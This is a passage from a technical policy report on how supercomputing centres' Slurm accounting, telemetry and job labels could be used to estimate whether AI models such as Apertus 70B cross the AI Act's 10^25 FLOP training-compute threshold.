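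Some centres do not charge projects for every job. Aachen does not charge for its development partition, and CINECA does not charge for a partition reserved for small data-analysis jobs, which users can keep using after their project has expired. These partitions are unlikely to account for a significant part of a large training run, but early access could. When a centre installs a new machine, it often invites selected teams to test it before normal operation, as Jülich did with JUREAP, its early-access programme for JUPITER. If a centre does not charge for such work, or for jobs its own staff run, the hours will be missing from the project's bill even if Slurm recorded every job.

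A project's recorded usage may not cover its whole lifetime. GWDG resets the used core-hours of its NHR projects to zero at the start of each quarter, so a project that used many core-hours for training from January to March would show none on 1 April. GWDG support staff can also move core-hours between quarters and correct limits. The AI Act counts training compute over the whole development of a model, so a regulator would have to add up the quarters or go back to the individual jobs.

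CINECA has announced several errors in its accounting. *Leonardo* (2024) reports that in April 2024 the centre found anomalous values after a week-long problem with the machine, and set to zero the budget consumed by all jobs that had ended between 21 and 28 March. A project that ran on 500 nodes for those eight days would have used 384,000 GPU-hours, none of which would have appeared in its balance. The centre wanted to avoid overcharging its users, but a regulator relying on these balances would have undercounted the compute used. The notice gives no information on whether Slurm's own entries for that week were correct.

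Other notices describe smaller interventions. CINECA's *Accounting issue* reports a fault that affected job billing on four systems from 14 February (no year is given), after which the centre recalculated the budgets. CINECA's *G100 and M100* describes a similar recalculation for two of these systems, covering jobs since 1 October. CINECA's *Leonardo* reports a separate bug that made many accounts on that system show the wrong consumption, and advises users to disregard the displayed balance until the centre has found the bug.

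None of these notices gives the size of the errors, so they cannot supply an error rate. They show that a centre may revise a project's balance weeks later, and that it detects at least some faults itself. Users have much more reason to complain when a centre charges them too much than when it charges too little. Undetected errors may therefore tend towards undercounting, which is worse for a regulator trying to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold.

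Outsiders are unlikely to find such errors. Slurm shows ordinary users only their own jobs by default, and centres can prevent them from asking for anyone else's. RWTH Aachen (2026) began enforcing this restriction in August 2026, without exceptions.

Centres keep usage records for different lengths of time. Slurm keeps job records indefinitely unless an administrator sets the database to delete them after a certain age, with or without archiving them first. Centres often delete detailed telemetry sooner, because readings taken every few seconds from thousands of chips fill a lot of storage. If a dispute arises a year after a run, the centre might still have a record of the hours used but not the telemetry that shows how hard the chips worked.

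### What the records leave out

Slurm has no field for a model's name, its parameter count or the number of tokens it has processed. It treats both a job that trains a language model and a job that simulates the climate as requests for nodes. The job name may hint at the purpose, but the user picks it and can call a main training run "test2".

Some fields show where the missing information might be. Slurm stores the directory in which the job ran and a pattern for the name of its output file. Training software usually prints its progress to that file, often including the number of steps completed. Someone who knows the configuration can use that number to work out how many tokens were processed. The file is in the project's storage, where project members can delete it. If the centre has enabled the option, Slurm also keeps a copy of the batch script. The script may state the model's size,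 but more often it names a separate configuration file that Slurm does not copy.

A centre also does not normally record what data a model learned from. LUMI bills projects for storage in terabyte-hours, but this figure does not reliably show how much training data a project held, because the saved states of a large model can take up as much space as its training text. Göttingen does not include storage in its accounts.

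A centre that uses the Slurm job scheduler could record which model each job belongs to without new software. Slurm has a field called the workload characterisation key, a free-text label that groups jobs across different accounts. The centre could require users on every language-model project to enter a model identifier there, and reject jobs without one. Because users would supply the label themselves, they could still hide part of a training run by giving some of its jobs a different identifier.

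## Converting accelerator-hours into FLOP

Usage records give machine time, but the AI Act's threshold is set in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission describes two ways for a provider to estimate this figure. The hardware-based estimate starts from the chips used and how long they ran, so an auditor can get much of the data for it from a centre's records. The architecture-based estimate starts from the model's size and the amount of training data, which centres do not normally record.

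### The Commission's two formulas

The hardware-based formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of GPUs, L the time in seconds for which the provider used them, H the peak performance of one GPU in FLOP/s, and U the average utilisation over that time. Usage records supply N and L together as GPU-hours, which an auditor multiplies by 3,600 to get GPU-seconds. The chip's datasheet supplies H for each number format. U has to come from somewhere else.

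If the number of GPUs changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. Slurm's job entries already divide a run into such periods. If the provider uses several types of chip, it averages their peak performance, weighted by the number of chips of each type.

The architecture-based formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission offers it for dense transformers. The transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models, and a dense one uses every parameter for every token. For mixture-of-experts models, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters, and they point out that a parameter costs four operations per token instead of six if the developer keeps it fixed while training the rest of the model.

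The Commission has itself converted GPU-hours into FLOP. Its guidelines estimate the training compute of eight unnamed models, two of them from hours. For Model H, a language model with 1 billion parameters, the model card (the developer's public summary) gives 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs. The Commission takes a peak of 989 TFLOP/s, or 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and assumes 50% utilisation:

370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

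The guidelines give this as 6.5 × 10^23. The method is sound, but the 50% utilisation figure looks doubtful for Model H. Under the architecture-based formula, a model with 1 billion parameters would need about 110 trillion tokens to use that much compute. The other language models on the Commission's list trained on between 3.3 trillion and 36 trillion. Model H may have used far more data than the rest, or many of its hours may have been spent on something other than training passes. But if it trained on 36 trillion tokens, its utilisation was only about 16%.

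### What the hours alone can rule out

Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so GPU-hours set an upper limit on the operations a project performed. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes 2.8 million GPU-hours. A project that used fewer H100-hours, with 16-bit arithmetic, cannot have reached the threshold on those chips.

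Real runs need many more hours than they would at peak performance. According to Erben and colleagues, language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of peak. The table shows how many H100-hours it takes to perform 10^25 FLOP.

| Utilisation | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 60% | 4.7 million | 2.3 million |
| 50% | 5.6 million | 2.8 million |
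| 30% | 9.4 million | 4.7 million |
| 20% | 14.0 million | 7.0 million |

These limits are enough to show that many projects on public machines could not have reached the threshold. Each winner of the Large AI Grand Challenge received 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI or Leonardo. Even if those machines had H100s, which are faster than their actual chips, 2 million hours at full 16-bit peak would yield only 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The Czech presentation on JUPITER listed a maximum grant equivalent to 880,000 GPU-hours. JUPITER's GPUs have the same 16-bit peak as the H100, so such a grant could not reach the threshold even with 8-bit arithmetic at full speed.

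If the EUROPA consortium's grant includes about 5 million GPU-hours on JUPITER, that share would reach 10^25 FLOP at 56% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic, or at 28% with 8-bit arithmetic. The hours alone therefore do not show whether the work would reach the threshold, and the consortium's other machines would add to the total.

The 8-bit column is a safe limit but is probably too low to use as a forecast. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-bit trial during the training of Apertus 8B, the smaller of the two Swiss models. The switch doubled the chips' theoretical peak, but throughput rose by only 26%, from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens per second per GPU. Based on the model's published dimensions, utilisation fell from about 36% to about 23%. After another 300 billion tokens, the model's error on its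 training data had risen noticeably, and the team went back to 16-bit arithmetic. An auditor who doubled the FLOP estimate because of the change in format would have overstated the compute in that period by more than half.

GPU-hours can give an upper limit on the FLOP used, but not a lower one, because they include time when the GPUs were idle. So no number of GPU-hours proves by itself that a model has crossed the threshold.

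### Apertus 70B worked in full

Apertus 70B makes a good test because its developers published the model's size, the amount of data, the GPU-hours and the speed of training. It is a dense model with 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens on Alps. The architecture-based formula gives

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Hernández-Cano and colleagues get a slightly higher figure, 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. They used a short program that adds up the operations in each part of the network. It gives about 4.5 × 10^11 operations per token, compared with 4.2 × 10^11 from the rule of thumb. Nearly all of the difference comes from attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in the same input. The rule of thumb leaves this step's comparisons out.

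For the hardware-based estimate, Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the main run at around 6 million GPU-hours. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at CSCS, reports over 6 million GPU-hours in roughly three months. Alps has Nvidia GH200 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s. The FLOP estimate depends heavily on the speed an auditor assumes.

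| Assumption | FLOP/s per GPU | FLOP for 6 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full 16-bit peak | 989 × 10^12 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 60% of peak | 593 × 10^12 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 50% of peak, as the Commission assumed for Model H | 495 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 20% of peak | 198 × 10^12 | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| Alps's 64-bit benchmark speed | 40 × 10^12 | 8.7 × 10^23 |

The true figure is close to 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies utilisation of about 32%, or about 30% with the short formula. The estimate reaches the threshold if utilisation is assumed to be 47%. An auditor who used the Commission's 50% would therefore conclude that Apertus 70B had crossed the threshold, although its training used only about two thirds of the threshold amount.

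In the last row, an auditor takes the machine's speed from a supercomputer ranking. Alps reached 434 × 10^15 FLOP/s on the HPL benchmark with its 10,752 GH200 chips, or about 40 TFLOP/s each. Rankings use 64-bit arithmetic, in which these chips are roughly 25 times slower than their 16-bit peak. The resulting estimate would be about an eighth of the real total.

The published throughput allows an independent check. At 4,096 GPUs, Apertus 70B processed 723 tokens per second per GPU. Multiplying this by 4.5 × 10^11 operations per token gives about 325 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 33% of peak. At that speed, 15 trillion tokens take about 5.8 million GPU-hours, so a run that used 6 million hours trained at nearly this speed throughout.

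Hernández-Cano and colleagues call their figure of 6 million GPU-hours an underestimate, because it leaves out model loading, early performance problems, failures and downtime. A centre bills most of that time. The team estimates that repeating the training, with overheads, would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, a slide presentation by Schlag, one of the project's leaders, also gives 4,096 GPUs for three months. The actual run moved between 2,048 and 4,096 GPUs, so the 8.8 million figure does not record its usage either. CSCS has not published the billed total, which is presumably above 6 million.

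The hours and the utilisation have to cover the same period. Over 8.8 million GPU-hours, average utilisation would be about 21%. If an auditor combined the 8.8 million hours from the bill with the 33% utilisation from the developers' throughput figure, the result would be 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. That is just above the threshold and more than 50% above the real total, even though both inputs are correct.

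### Where the lost hours went

Large runs fail often. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the average time between failures at a few hours. The software saved the model's state every 250 training steps, or roughly every 24 minutes at full scale, so each failure lost an average of about 12 minutes of work on thousands of GPUs. The job then had to restart, load the model and return to full speed.

Coles and colleagues report that a fault in the operating system's kernel frequently crashed nodes during long jobs. They also report that unrelated projects slowed the shared file system, which left the GPUs waiting for training data, and that a defective software library made large jobs almost certain to crash at the start. Neither publication gives the total time lost, but all of these problems lower utilisation without reducing the accelerator-hours charged.

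Utilisation also falls as a job uses more GPUs, because they constantly exchange results and each one spends longer waiting. Apertus 70B on 4,096 GPUs kept 80% of the per-GPU speed it had on 32. By the same arithmetic as before, the small job ran at about 41% of peak and the large one at 33%. An auditor therefore cannot apply the utilisation measured in a short test on a few nodes to the main run.

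### Two later runs on the same machine

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports a fuller set of measurements for the next version of both models. The team continued training the 8-billion-parameter model on about 4 trillion more tokens and the 70-billion-parameter model on about 2 trillion, including image and audio data. The report gives GPU speed, tokens processed and elapsed hours for each stage, so readers can apply both the hardware-based and architecture-based methods to the same run.

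The FLOP totals in the table come from the token counts and the measured operations per token. They cover only the main stages. The last column shows how many FLOP the GPU-hours would give at 50% utilisation.

| Run | GPU-hours | FLOP from tokens | Implied utilisation | FLOP at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, original training | about 6 million | 6.7 × 10^24 | 32% | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, continued training | 1.5 million | 9.2 × 10^23 | 17% | 2.7 × 10^24 |
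| Apertus 1.5 8B, continued training | 225,000 | 2.2 × 10^23 | 27% | 4.0 × 10^23 |

All three runs achieved well under 50% of peak, and assuming 50% overstates the compute of the larger Apertus 1.5 model nearly threefold. Its GPUs ran at 20–33% of peak during training. Xu and colleagues found that the effective rate, which counts every hour the jobs held the hardware, was roughly 30% lower. The longest stage took 463 hours and had 65 segments, because each new Slurm job started another one. The smaller model lost very little time this way.

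These three runs are weak evidence about other machines because they share a supercomputer, a chip, much of the software and many of the same people. Alps caps each GH200 module at 660 watts, so the chips cannot reach their nominal peak. Xu and colleagues warn that utilisation figures therefore understate how efficiently the software runs. This causes no error in converting hours to FLOP, provided that H and U refer to the same peak.

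The architecture-based formula, 6 × P × D, also fails for the later stages. The team finished by training on much longer inputs, of up to 262,144 tokens, where attention accounts for most of the arithmetic. The larger model then needed about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per token, three times as many as in its main stages, and the formula would miss two thirds of them. The effect on the total is small here because the team used only about 50 billion tokens at that length, but a provider that trained mainly on long inputs could not rely on the formula.

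Because Apertus 1.5 70B started from the weights of the original model, its cumulative compute includes the original training. The total is 7.85 × 10^24 FLOP, made up of 6.74 × 10^24 for the original training, 0.92 × 10^24 for the main stages of continued training and about 0.19 × 10^24 for the long inputs. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would add to this. The most advanced model in the Apertus family is therefore much closer to the threshold than it would appear from its own 1.5 million GPU-hours.

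Allocated hours can also overstate training compute. Xu and colleagues report about 2 million GPU-hours in the logged training runs, but 9 million allocated over the whole project. At 30% utilisation, 9 million hours convert to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about seven times the compute in the two models' logged runs combined.

### The 30% margin

The European Commission accepts any estimation method if, in the provider's best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It allows this because providers may have to estimate before training ends. They must also document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty.

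With this margin, an estimate E covers everything from 0.7E to 1.3E. That range includes 10^25 FLOP when E is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, so an estimate in this band does not settle which side of the threshold the model is on. The original Apertus 70B, at 6.74 × 10^24, is outside the band, since an error of 30% would raise it only to 8.8 × 10^24. Apertus 1.5 70B, at 7.85 × 10^24, is just inside.

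The annex neither requires a provider to add 30% as a precaution nor allows it to subtract 30% to avoid notification. Apertus 1.5 70B is unusually transparent. Anyone can count its tokens and parameters, so the error is probably much smaller than 30%, although including the missing fine-tuning compute could only raise the total.

An estimate based on GPU-hours can miss the 30% margin through error in utilisation alone, even though the hours and the chip's peak performance are fairly certain and leave nearly all of the margin for that error. If an auditor assumes 40% utilisation, the middle of the typical range, and the true value is 20%, the estimate is twice the real figure. If the true value is 60%, the estimate is a third too low. The Commission's 50% utilisation figure also misses the margin for Apertus 70B. It gives 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, and 30% below that is 7.5 × 10^24, still above the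 real total.

### Readings that would narrow the range

The most useful measurement is the number of tokens processed per second, which training software normally logs. Multiplying this rate by the operations per token, then dividing by the number of GPUs times the peak FLOP per second of each, gives utilisation. An auditor who has the log and knows the model's size can also calculate total FLOP without the GPU-hours, by multiplying total tokens by operations per token. If the GPU-hours are also available, the auditor can use them to check the log.

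Without the log, the auditor depends on hardware telemetry. Nvidia's "GPU utilisation" would be badly misleading because it measures only how long a chip was busy. An auditor who entered a reading of 98% for Apertus 70B would get 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the real total and twice the threshold.

Tensor-core activity is a better substitute, but an auditor would need to know the clock speed as well as the number format. During the Apertus campaign, engineers used a Slurm option that moved power from a chip's memory to its computing cores, which raised the clock speed. Two jobs with the same tensor-core activity could therefore perform different numbers of operations if only one used that option.

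Telemetry also has to cover the whole run. If telemetry for the larger Apertus 1.5 model came only from periods of steady training, it would miss the loading, saving and stalling that cut the effective rate by roughly 30%. Multiplying the steady rate by all the billed hours would overstate the compute by more than 40%, which exceeds the Commission's margin.

According to Erben and colleagues, a verifier using the hardware-based method would need utilisation logs for the entire duration of training, the share of peak performance that the model's own arithmetic achieved, and the chips' peak in the number format used. They see a particular problem when several programs share a GPU, because current tools cannot measure utilisation for each one separately. If the programs use different formats, they recommend using the peak for the smallest format, which is the highest. This may overstate the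 total, but they prefer an overestimate when the purpose is to identify risky models.

Some of this measurement may become routine. CSCS is developing small tools, which Coles and colleagues call saturation scorers, that run alongside a user's program and combine many hardware readings into a score of how close the GPU is to its limits. The centre intends them to help users find waste before an expensive run, and describes the scores as approximate. The average score over every job in a project would still be much better evidence than an assumed 50%.

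### Comparing the estimates with each other and with energy

Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates to verify what a provider declares. The provider states the number of parameters and tokens, the centre supplies the GPU-hours, and the verifier calculates the utilisation that would make the two estimates agree. Apertus 70B passes easily, since its implied utilisation of 32% is ordinary. An implied utilisation of 90% would suggest that some training took place on other machines, or that the provider used a lower-precision format than it declared.

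Low implied utilisation is much harder to interpret. If a provider with the same 6 million GPU-hours declared only half of its tokens, and so half its compute, the implied utilisation would be 16%. That looks suspicious next to the original Apertus 70B but almost matches the 17% of Apertus 1.5. The comparison would probably expose a tenfold understatement, but a twofold one could pass as an inefficient run. A provider could therefore train a model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and declare 7.5 × 10^24 without being detected this way.

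Energy use could help show whether the GPUs were working during the hours in question. The published energy figures for Apertus cannot do this because they are derived from those hours. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the original training used about 5 gigawatt-hours, assuming 560 watts per module over the 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, and Xu and colleagues used the same method. The check needs meter readings, such as the energy values that Slurm can store for each job.

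Measured energy has its own weaknesses, as an experiment with a much smaller model shows. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) compares repeated training runs of FourCastNet, a weather-forecasting neural network, on different numbers and types of GPU.

| GPUs | GPU-hours | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 H100 | 421 | 116 |
| 16 H100 | 516 | 145 |
| 32 H100 | 663 | 174 |
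| 4 A100 | 560 | 121 |
| 16 A100 | 693 | 145 |
| 32 A100 | 909 | 176 |

Energy use varied less across chip types than hours did. Training on four of the older A100s took a third more hours than training on four H100s, but only 4% more energy. An auditor who converted the hours using the Commission's peak values (300 TFLOP/s for the A100 and 989 TFLOP/s for the H100) and assumed the same utilisation for both chips would credit the H100 run with about 2.5 times as much compute as the A100 run, although both runs trained the same network.

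Across job sizes, energy was not much better than GPU-hours for estimating FLOP. Going from 4 to 32 H100s raised GPU-hours by 57% and energy by 51%, presumably because the GPUs spent more time and power exchanging data. If both runs did the same amount of training, the energy per operation rose by half. A verifier could reasonably use energy to find long idle periods, or projects whose chips drew far less power than those in similar runs. But energy would not bring a FLOP estimate within 30% of the true value unless the centre had first measured a comparable model on the same machine at the same scale.

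## Matching recorded jobs to one model

The AI Act applies its threshold to each model, but a supercomputing centre records usage by project and job, so an auditor has to decide which jobs to count towards a model. Even an exact conversion from GPU-hours to FLOP gives only the compute of the jobs the auditor included.

### The Apertus campaign in the job records

Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge a single project number on Alps, a06, for their work on Apertus. That work included the released models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trial models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters used to compare designs, and a short replication of another developer's model.

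At the smaller model's normal 16-bit speed, training on its 15 trillion tokens would take about 600,000 GPU-hours, a tenth of the roughly 6 million in the larger model's main run. An auditor who assigned both runs to the larger model would overstate its hours by about 10%. If a project trained two models of equal size, the same mistake would double the figure.

An auditor can first sort the jobs by cluster. Coles and colleagues describe two separate Slurm clusters within Alps. Clariden, with about 1,500 nodes of GH200 chips, handled development, pre-training and fine-tuning. Bristen, with older A100 chips, mainly handled data preparation, evaluation and inference, which means running a finished model. This division doesn't match the legal one between compute that counts toward the threshold and compute that doesn't. Evaluation is exempt, but generating private training data counts, and either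 could run on Bristen. CSCS is also moving Bristen from Slurm to Kubernetes, which also runs programs across many machines, so an auditor of a later campaign may need a second set of records.

CSCS staff can move nodes between platforms by changing a configuration label, and did so during the campaign to speed up training before the release deadline. Multiplying Clariden's size by the campaign's length would therefore give the wrong number of hours. Slurm's job entries avoid this problem because they list the nodes each job held.

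The successive jobs of one run are easier to connect. Jobs could last at most 48 hours, so a three-month run needed at least 45 of them, and more after failures. Each job submitted the next one once it had started properly. The team used a Slurm option that lets only one job with a given name and user run at a time, so all the jobs in a chain had the same name and user. An auditor could follow the chain through the records as long as nobody renamed the job, had a colleague submit it or reused the name for another model.

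| What the auditor wants to know | Evidence in the job entries | Answer without the team's help |
|---|---|---|
| Which jobs continued the same run | Same user and job name, one job after another | Usually |
| Which jobs were small tests | Number of nodes and hours | Mostly |
| When the 70B run ended and the 8B run began | Change in job name or size | Probably, but not which model was which |
| Whether a job pre-trained or fine-tuned a model | None | No |
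| Whether a Bristen job generated data or evaluated a model | None | No |
| Whether a run contributed to the released model | None | No |

Dates help with the third row. Large-scale pre-training ran from March to early August 2025, and the team finished the 70B model before the 8B one. But an auditor would know the order in which the models were finished only from the team's own account.

In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model learns from scores given to its own answers. Each job runs copies of the model to produce answers and also updates the model's parameters. On Alps, these jobs used thousands of GPUs for 18 to 24 hours at a time. Both kinds of work probably count towards the threshold, so the auditor doesn't need to separate them.

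The record of which jobs belong to which model also has to last for years. Apertus 1.5 continues from the original weights, so its total includes jobs from 2025. Erben and colleagues note that frequent updates make it increasingly hard to tell a new model from a modified version of an old one. The Commission's rule that a provider's later work belongs to the same model settles many of these cases, but only if someone can still identify the old jobs.

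### Models trained in more than one place

The US research institute Ai2 trained its open language model OLMo separately on a public machine and a commercial one, rather than splitting one run between them. According to *OLMo* (2024), the team used up to 256 nodes of LUMI, the public machine, and 27 nodes of a cluster belonging to the company MosaicML. It compared the two runs to check that its software worked equally well on AMD and Nvidia chips. After 2 trillion tokens, the two models performed almost identically.

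Adding the two sets of hours would therefore attribute the compute of two models to one. The error would have no legal effect here, because training a model with 7 billion parameters on about 2.5 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the threshold. If each run had used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, however, the total would exceed the threshold even though neither run had reached it.

It is harder to tell which work on Ai2's later models was done at which site. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) acknowledges Google's help in setting up the training environment and the cloud company Cirrascale's support for Ai2's own cluster. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training on a cluster of Nvidia H100 chips and also acknowledges resources at Oak Ridge, a US government supercomputing centre. An acknowledgement like this doesn't establish whether the public machine was used to train the model, prepare its data or test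 it.

*Olmo 3* also reports that, after pre-training the 32-billion-parameter model, the team ran the next stage, "midtraining", twice with the data in a different order each time, then averaged the resulting weights. In the job records, the second run could look like a repeat of a failed first attempt, but both runs contributed to the final weights, so both count towards the model's training compute.

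This problem will arise at a much larger scale if the EUROPA consortium trains its model partly on EuroHPC machines and partly on Domyn's own cluster. No single centre would then have the complete record, and project numbers and usernames might not match across centres.

Hours from different machines also need converting to FLOP before they can be added. GPU counts can differ even for one machine. *OLMo* counts four GPUs in a LUMI node and *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) counts eight, so a 256-node job uses 1,024 GPUs by the first count and 2,048 by the second.

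One centre's record counts only the compute used there, so it can only set a lower bound on the model's total. Suppose a centre's job records and the training log together establish that a model used 4 × 10^24 FLOP on its machine. If the team used another 7 × 10^24 FLOP on a commercial cluster, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the model has crossed the threshold. Even the lower bound depends on measured utilisation. Multiplying hours by peak speed gives an upper limit only for the work on that machine, so a small public allocation rules out a crossing only if the model used no significant compute elsewhere. A developer could also deliberately split its training between sites to avoid notice.

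### Recognising the kind of work from job data

If users don't label their jobs, a centre can try to infer the kind of work from measurements of the hardware. Administrators have reasons to do this, such as finding inefficient programs or stopping cryptocurrency mining.

In *Detecting and Identifying Applications by Job Signatures in HPC Systems*, Li, Cook and Chen used more than 18,000 jobs from April and May 2021 on Cori, a supercomputer at NERSC, a US government computing centre in California. They summarised each job's power draw, memory use and instructions per processor cycle with nine statistics each, such as the median and the spread. Together, these statistics formed the job's "signature". They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognise the program from the job's signature.

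The method performed best on WRF, a weather model, and worst on NWChem, a chemistry program. The researchers acknowledge that the results were not always good. The study covered only CPUs because GPU measurements were not yet available. The researchers took the correct answers from names in users' job scripts, so they had to leave out jobs with uninformative names. *ARcode* (Li, Cook and Chen, 2023) later tried encoding the monitoring data as images to avoid relying on hand-selected features.

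Other groups found similar signatures. Gallo, White and colleagues at the University at Buffalo combined job accounts and performance data with information about the program each job ran, and concluded that widely used scientific programs have characteristic patterns. Sandia National Laboratories reported that a similar technique, Taxonomist, achieved an F-score above 95% on a mixture of benchmarks, cryptocurrency miners and normal use. The F-score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. These techniques help identify a known program, but two teams can train different models with the same program.

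*The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021) released job-level processor and GPU usage, memory use and file-system logs from a working cluster. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang, Chen and colleagues labelled 3,430 neural-network training jobs from the dataset by network design. The 26 classes include several sizes of image-recognition network and two language models from the BERT family, which are tiny by current standards.

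The classifiers received about a minute of readings from seven GPU sensors. The best, a random forest, identified the network correctly 93% of the time from the middle minute of a job. On the first minute, the best result was about 83%, possibly because loading data looks much the same for every model. Some jobs supplied several of the dataset's more than 17,000 GPU recordings. If recordings from one job appeared in both the training and the test data, the accuracy figures would be too high. Every job was a training job, so the experiment had no category for inference or physics simulation.

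*Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) shows how a large centre can connect measurements to jobs. On Perlmutter, a newer NERSC machine, the monitoring system sampled every GPU every ten seconds but did not record job numbers. The researchers matched each sample to the Slurm job that held the node at that time, which gave them data on 75,703 jobs in March 2025. They estimated the chips' computing speed by multiplying peak speed by the share of time the relevant circuits were active. An auditor could use the same method to estimate the FLOP of each job, then group the jobs by model and add up the results.

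The study sorted jobs by whether calculation or memory access limited them, and found that memory limited 81%. This classification doesn't identify a job's purpose. *Minos* (2026), which groups GPU work by power and performance, has the same limitation. It puts DeePMD, which applies deep learning to molecular simulation, in the same power class as OpenFold, which runs a trained model to predict how proteins fold.

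In tests, classifiers can now tell training from other work quite reliably. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) sampled nine standard Nvidia readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded five seconds at a time. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models absent from its training data.

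The method works because training, unlike inference, calculates and applies changes to the model's parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp found this update especially easy to recognise, because the chip draws less power while it waits for its memory.

These accuracies could be lower on a real supercomputer. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs per run, and in a run on thousands, the chips spend more time exchanging results. Both experiments used Nvidia chips, whereas LUMI has AMD chips. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training runs as training. In a month of 75,703 jobs, none of them training, that rate would produce about 2,300 false alarms, though an auditor could dismiss most of those from small jobs. Operators who disguise their work can lower the detection rate further.

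None of these classifiers can separate pre-training from fine-tuning. Both 2026 experiments reasonably put fine-tuning in the training class, since pre-training and fine-tuning differ in their starting weights and data but run the chips through the same cycle of steps. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using the scale and configuration of the hardware as a first clue to the kind of work, but scale can mislead. The continued training of Apertus 1.5 70B took 1.5 million GPU-hours, more than twice what the original 8B model would have needed for its whole pre-training.

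The law's distinction also differs from the one classifiers detect between training and inference. The law counts fine-tuning the main model and generating private data, but not training a reward model or evaluation. Fine-tuning and reward-model training both look like training, and data generation and evaluation both look like inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as they converge. An auditor could use a classifier to find jobs worth asking about, but not to calculate a model's cumulative training compute.

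### Tying each job to a model

The most direct remedy is to put a model identifier in Slurm's free-text label for every job. The centre could issue the identifier when a large pre-training run begins, and the team would keep using it for fine-tuning and later versions. If the model builds on existing weights, the label should also name the model they came from. The two midtraining runs that were merged to make Olmo 3 32B, for example, would carry the same identifier.

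If users declared the purpose of each job, the centre could sort jobs in ways that telemetry can't. Users could choose from a short list based on the Commission's categories: pre-training, fine-tuning, data generation, evaluation, exploratory research and training of auxiliary models. The centre could require a label for every hour, so that the labelled hours add up to the project's total. A team could still describe part of its main run as exploratory research, but an auditor would have reason to question 3 million GPU-hours in that category. Classifiers would also become more useful, because they could check the declarations. If a 500-node job labelled "evaluation" showed the power pattern of training, an auditor would know to ask about that job.

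Labels alone can't prove that a job contributed to the final model. To show that it did, the training software could record the job number in its log and in each saved state, along with the number of training steps completed and the saved state from which the job started. An auditor could then work backwards from the released weights to the first job. Branches that the team abandoned would not appear in this sequence, and the auditor could ask about them separately.

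Keeping the weights from every saved state of Apertus 70B would take more than 500 terabytes. At the batch size that the Apertus team used in its largest scaling tests, 15 trillion tokens take about 890,000 training steps. Saving every 250 steps gives about 3,600 saved states, each with about 150 gigabytes of weights. A short digital fingerprint of each file, stored with the job number and step count, takes almost no space and would let an auditor check any saved state that the team has kept.

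Some centres already do part of this work for their own reasons. During the Apertus campaign, CSCS engineers combined progress data from the training logs with system measurements to find the causes of slowdowns. Coles and colleagues also describe plans for searchable catalogues combining such data. The Apertus team has also published its training scripts and intermediate saved states, so such an open project would need to supply little more than the identifiers.

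Labelling a long training run takes very little effort. The team sets the label once, and the launch script copies it to each new job it submits. Exploratory work is harder to label, because a researcher testing an idea may not know which model, if any, will use it. With a single "research" label for such jobs, researchers would not have to guess, and the team could revise the label if a test run later became the start of the real model.

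Requiring every user of a centre to label their jobs would be hard to justify. On Perlmutter, 85% of the GPU jobs that Cankur and colleagues analysed used a single node, and most projects at a public centre have nothing to do with general-purpose AI. But exempting small jobs would leave a gap, because data generation and evaluation can run as thousands of separate single-node jobs. Setting the limit by project would be better. On H100-class chips, 900,000 GPU-hours at full 16-bit peak give just under a third of the threshold, so a centre could require labels only from language-model projects with larger allocations. To identify models trained under several smaller grants, the centre could ask applicants where else they plan to train the model.

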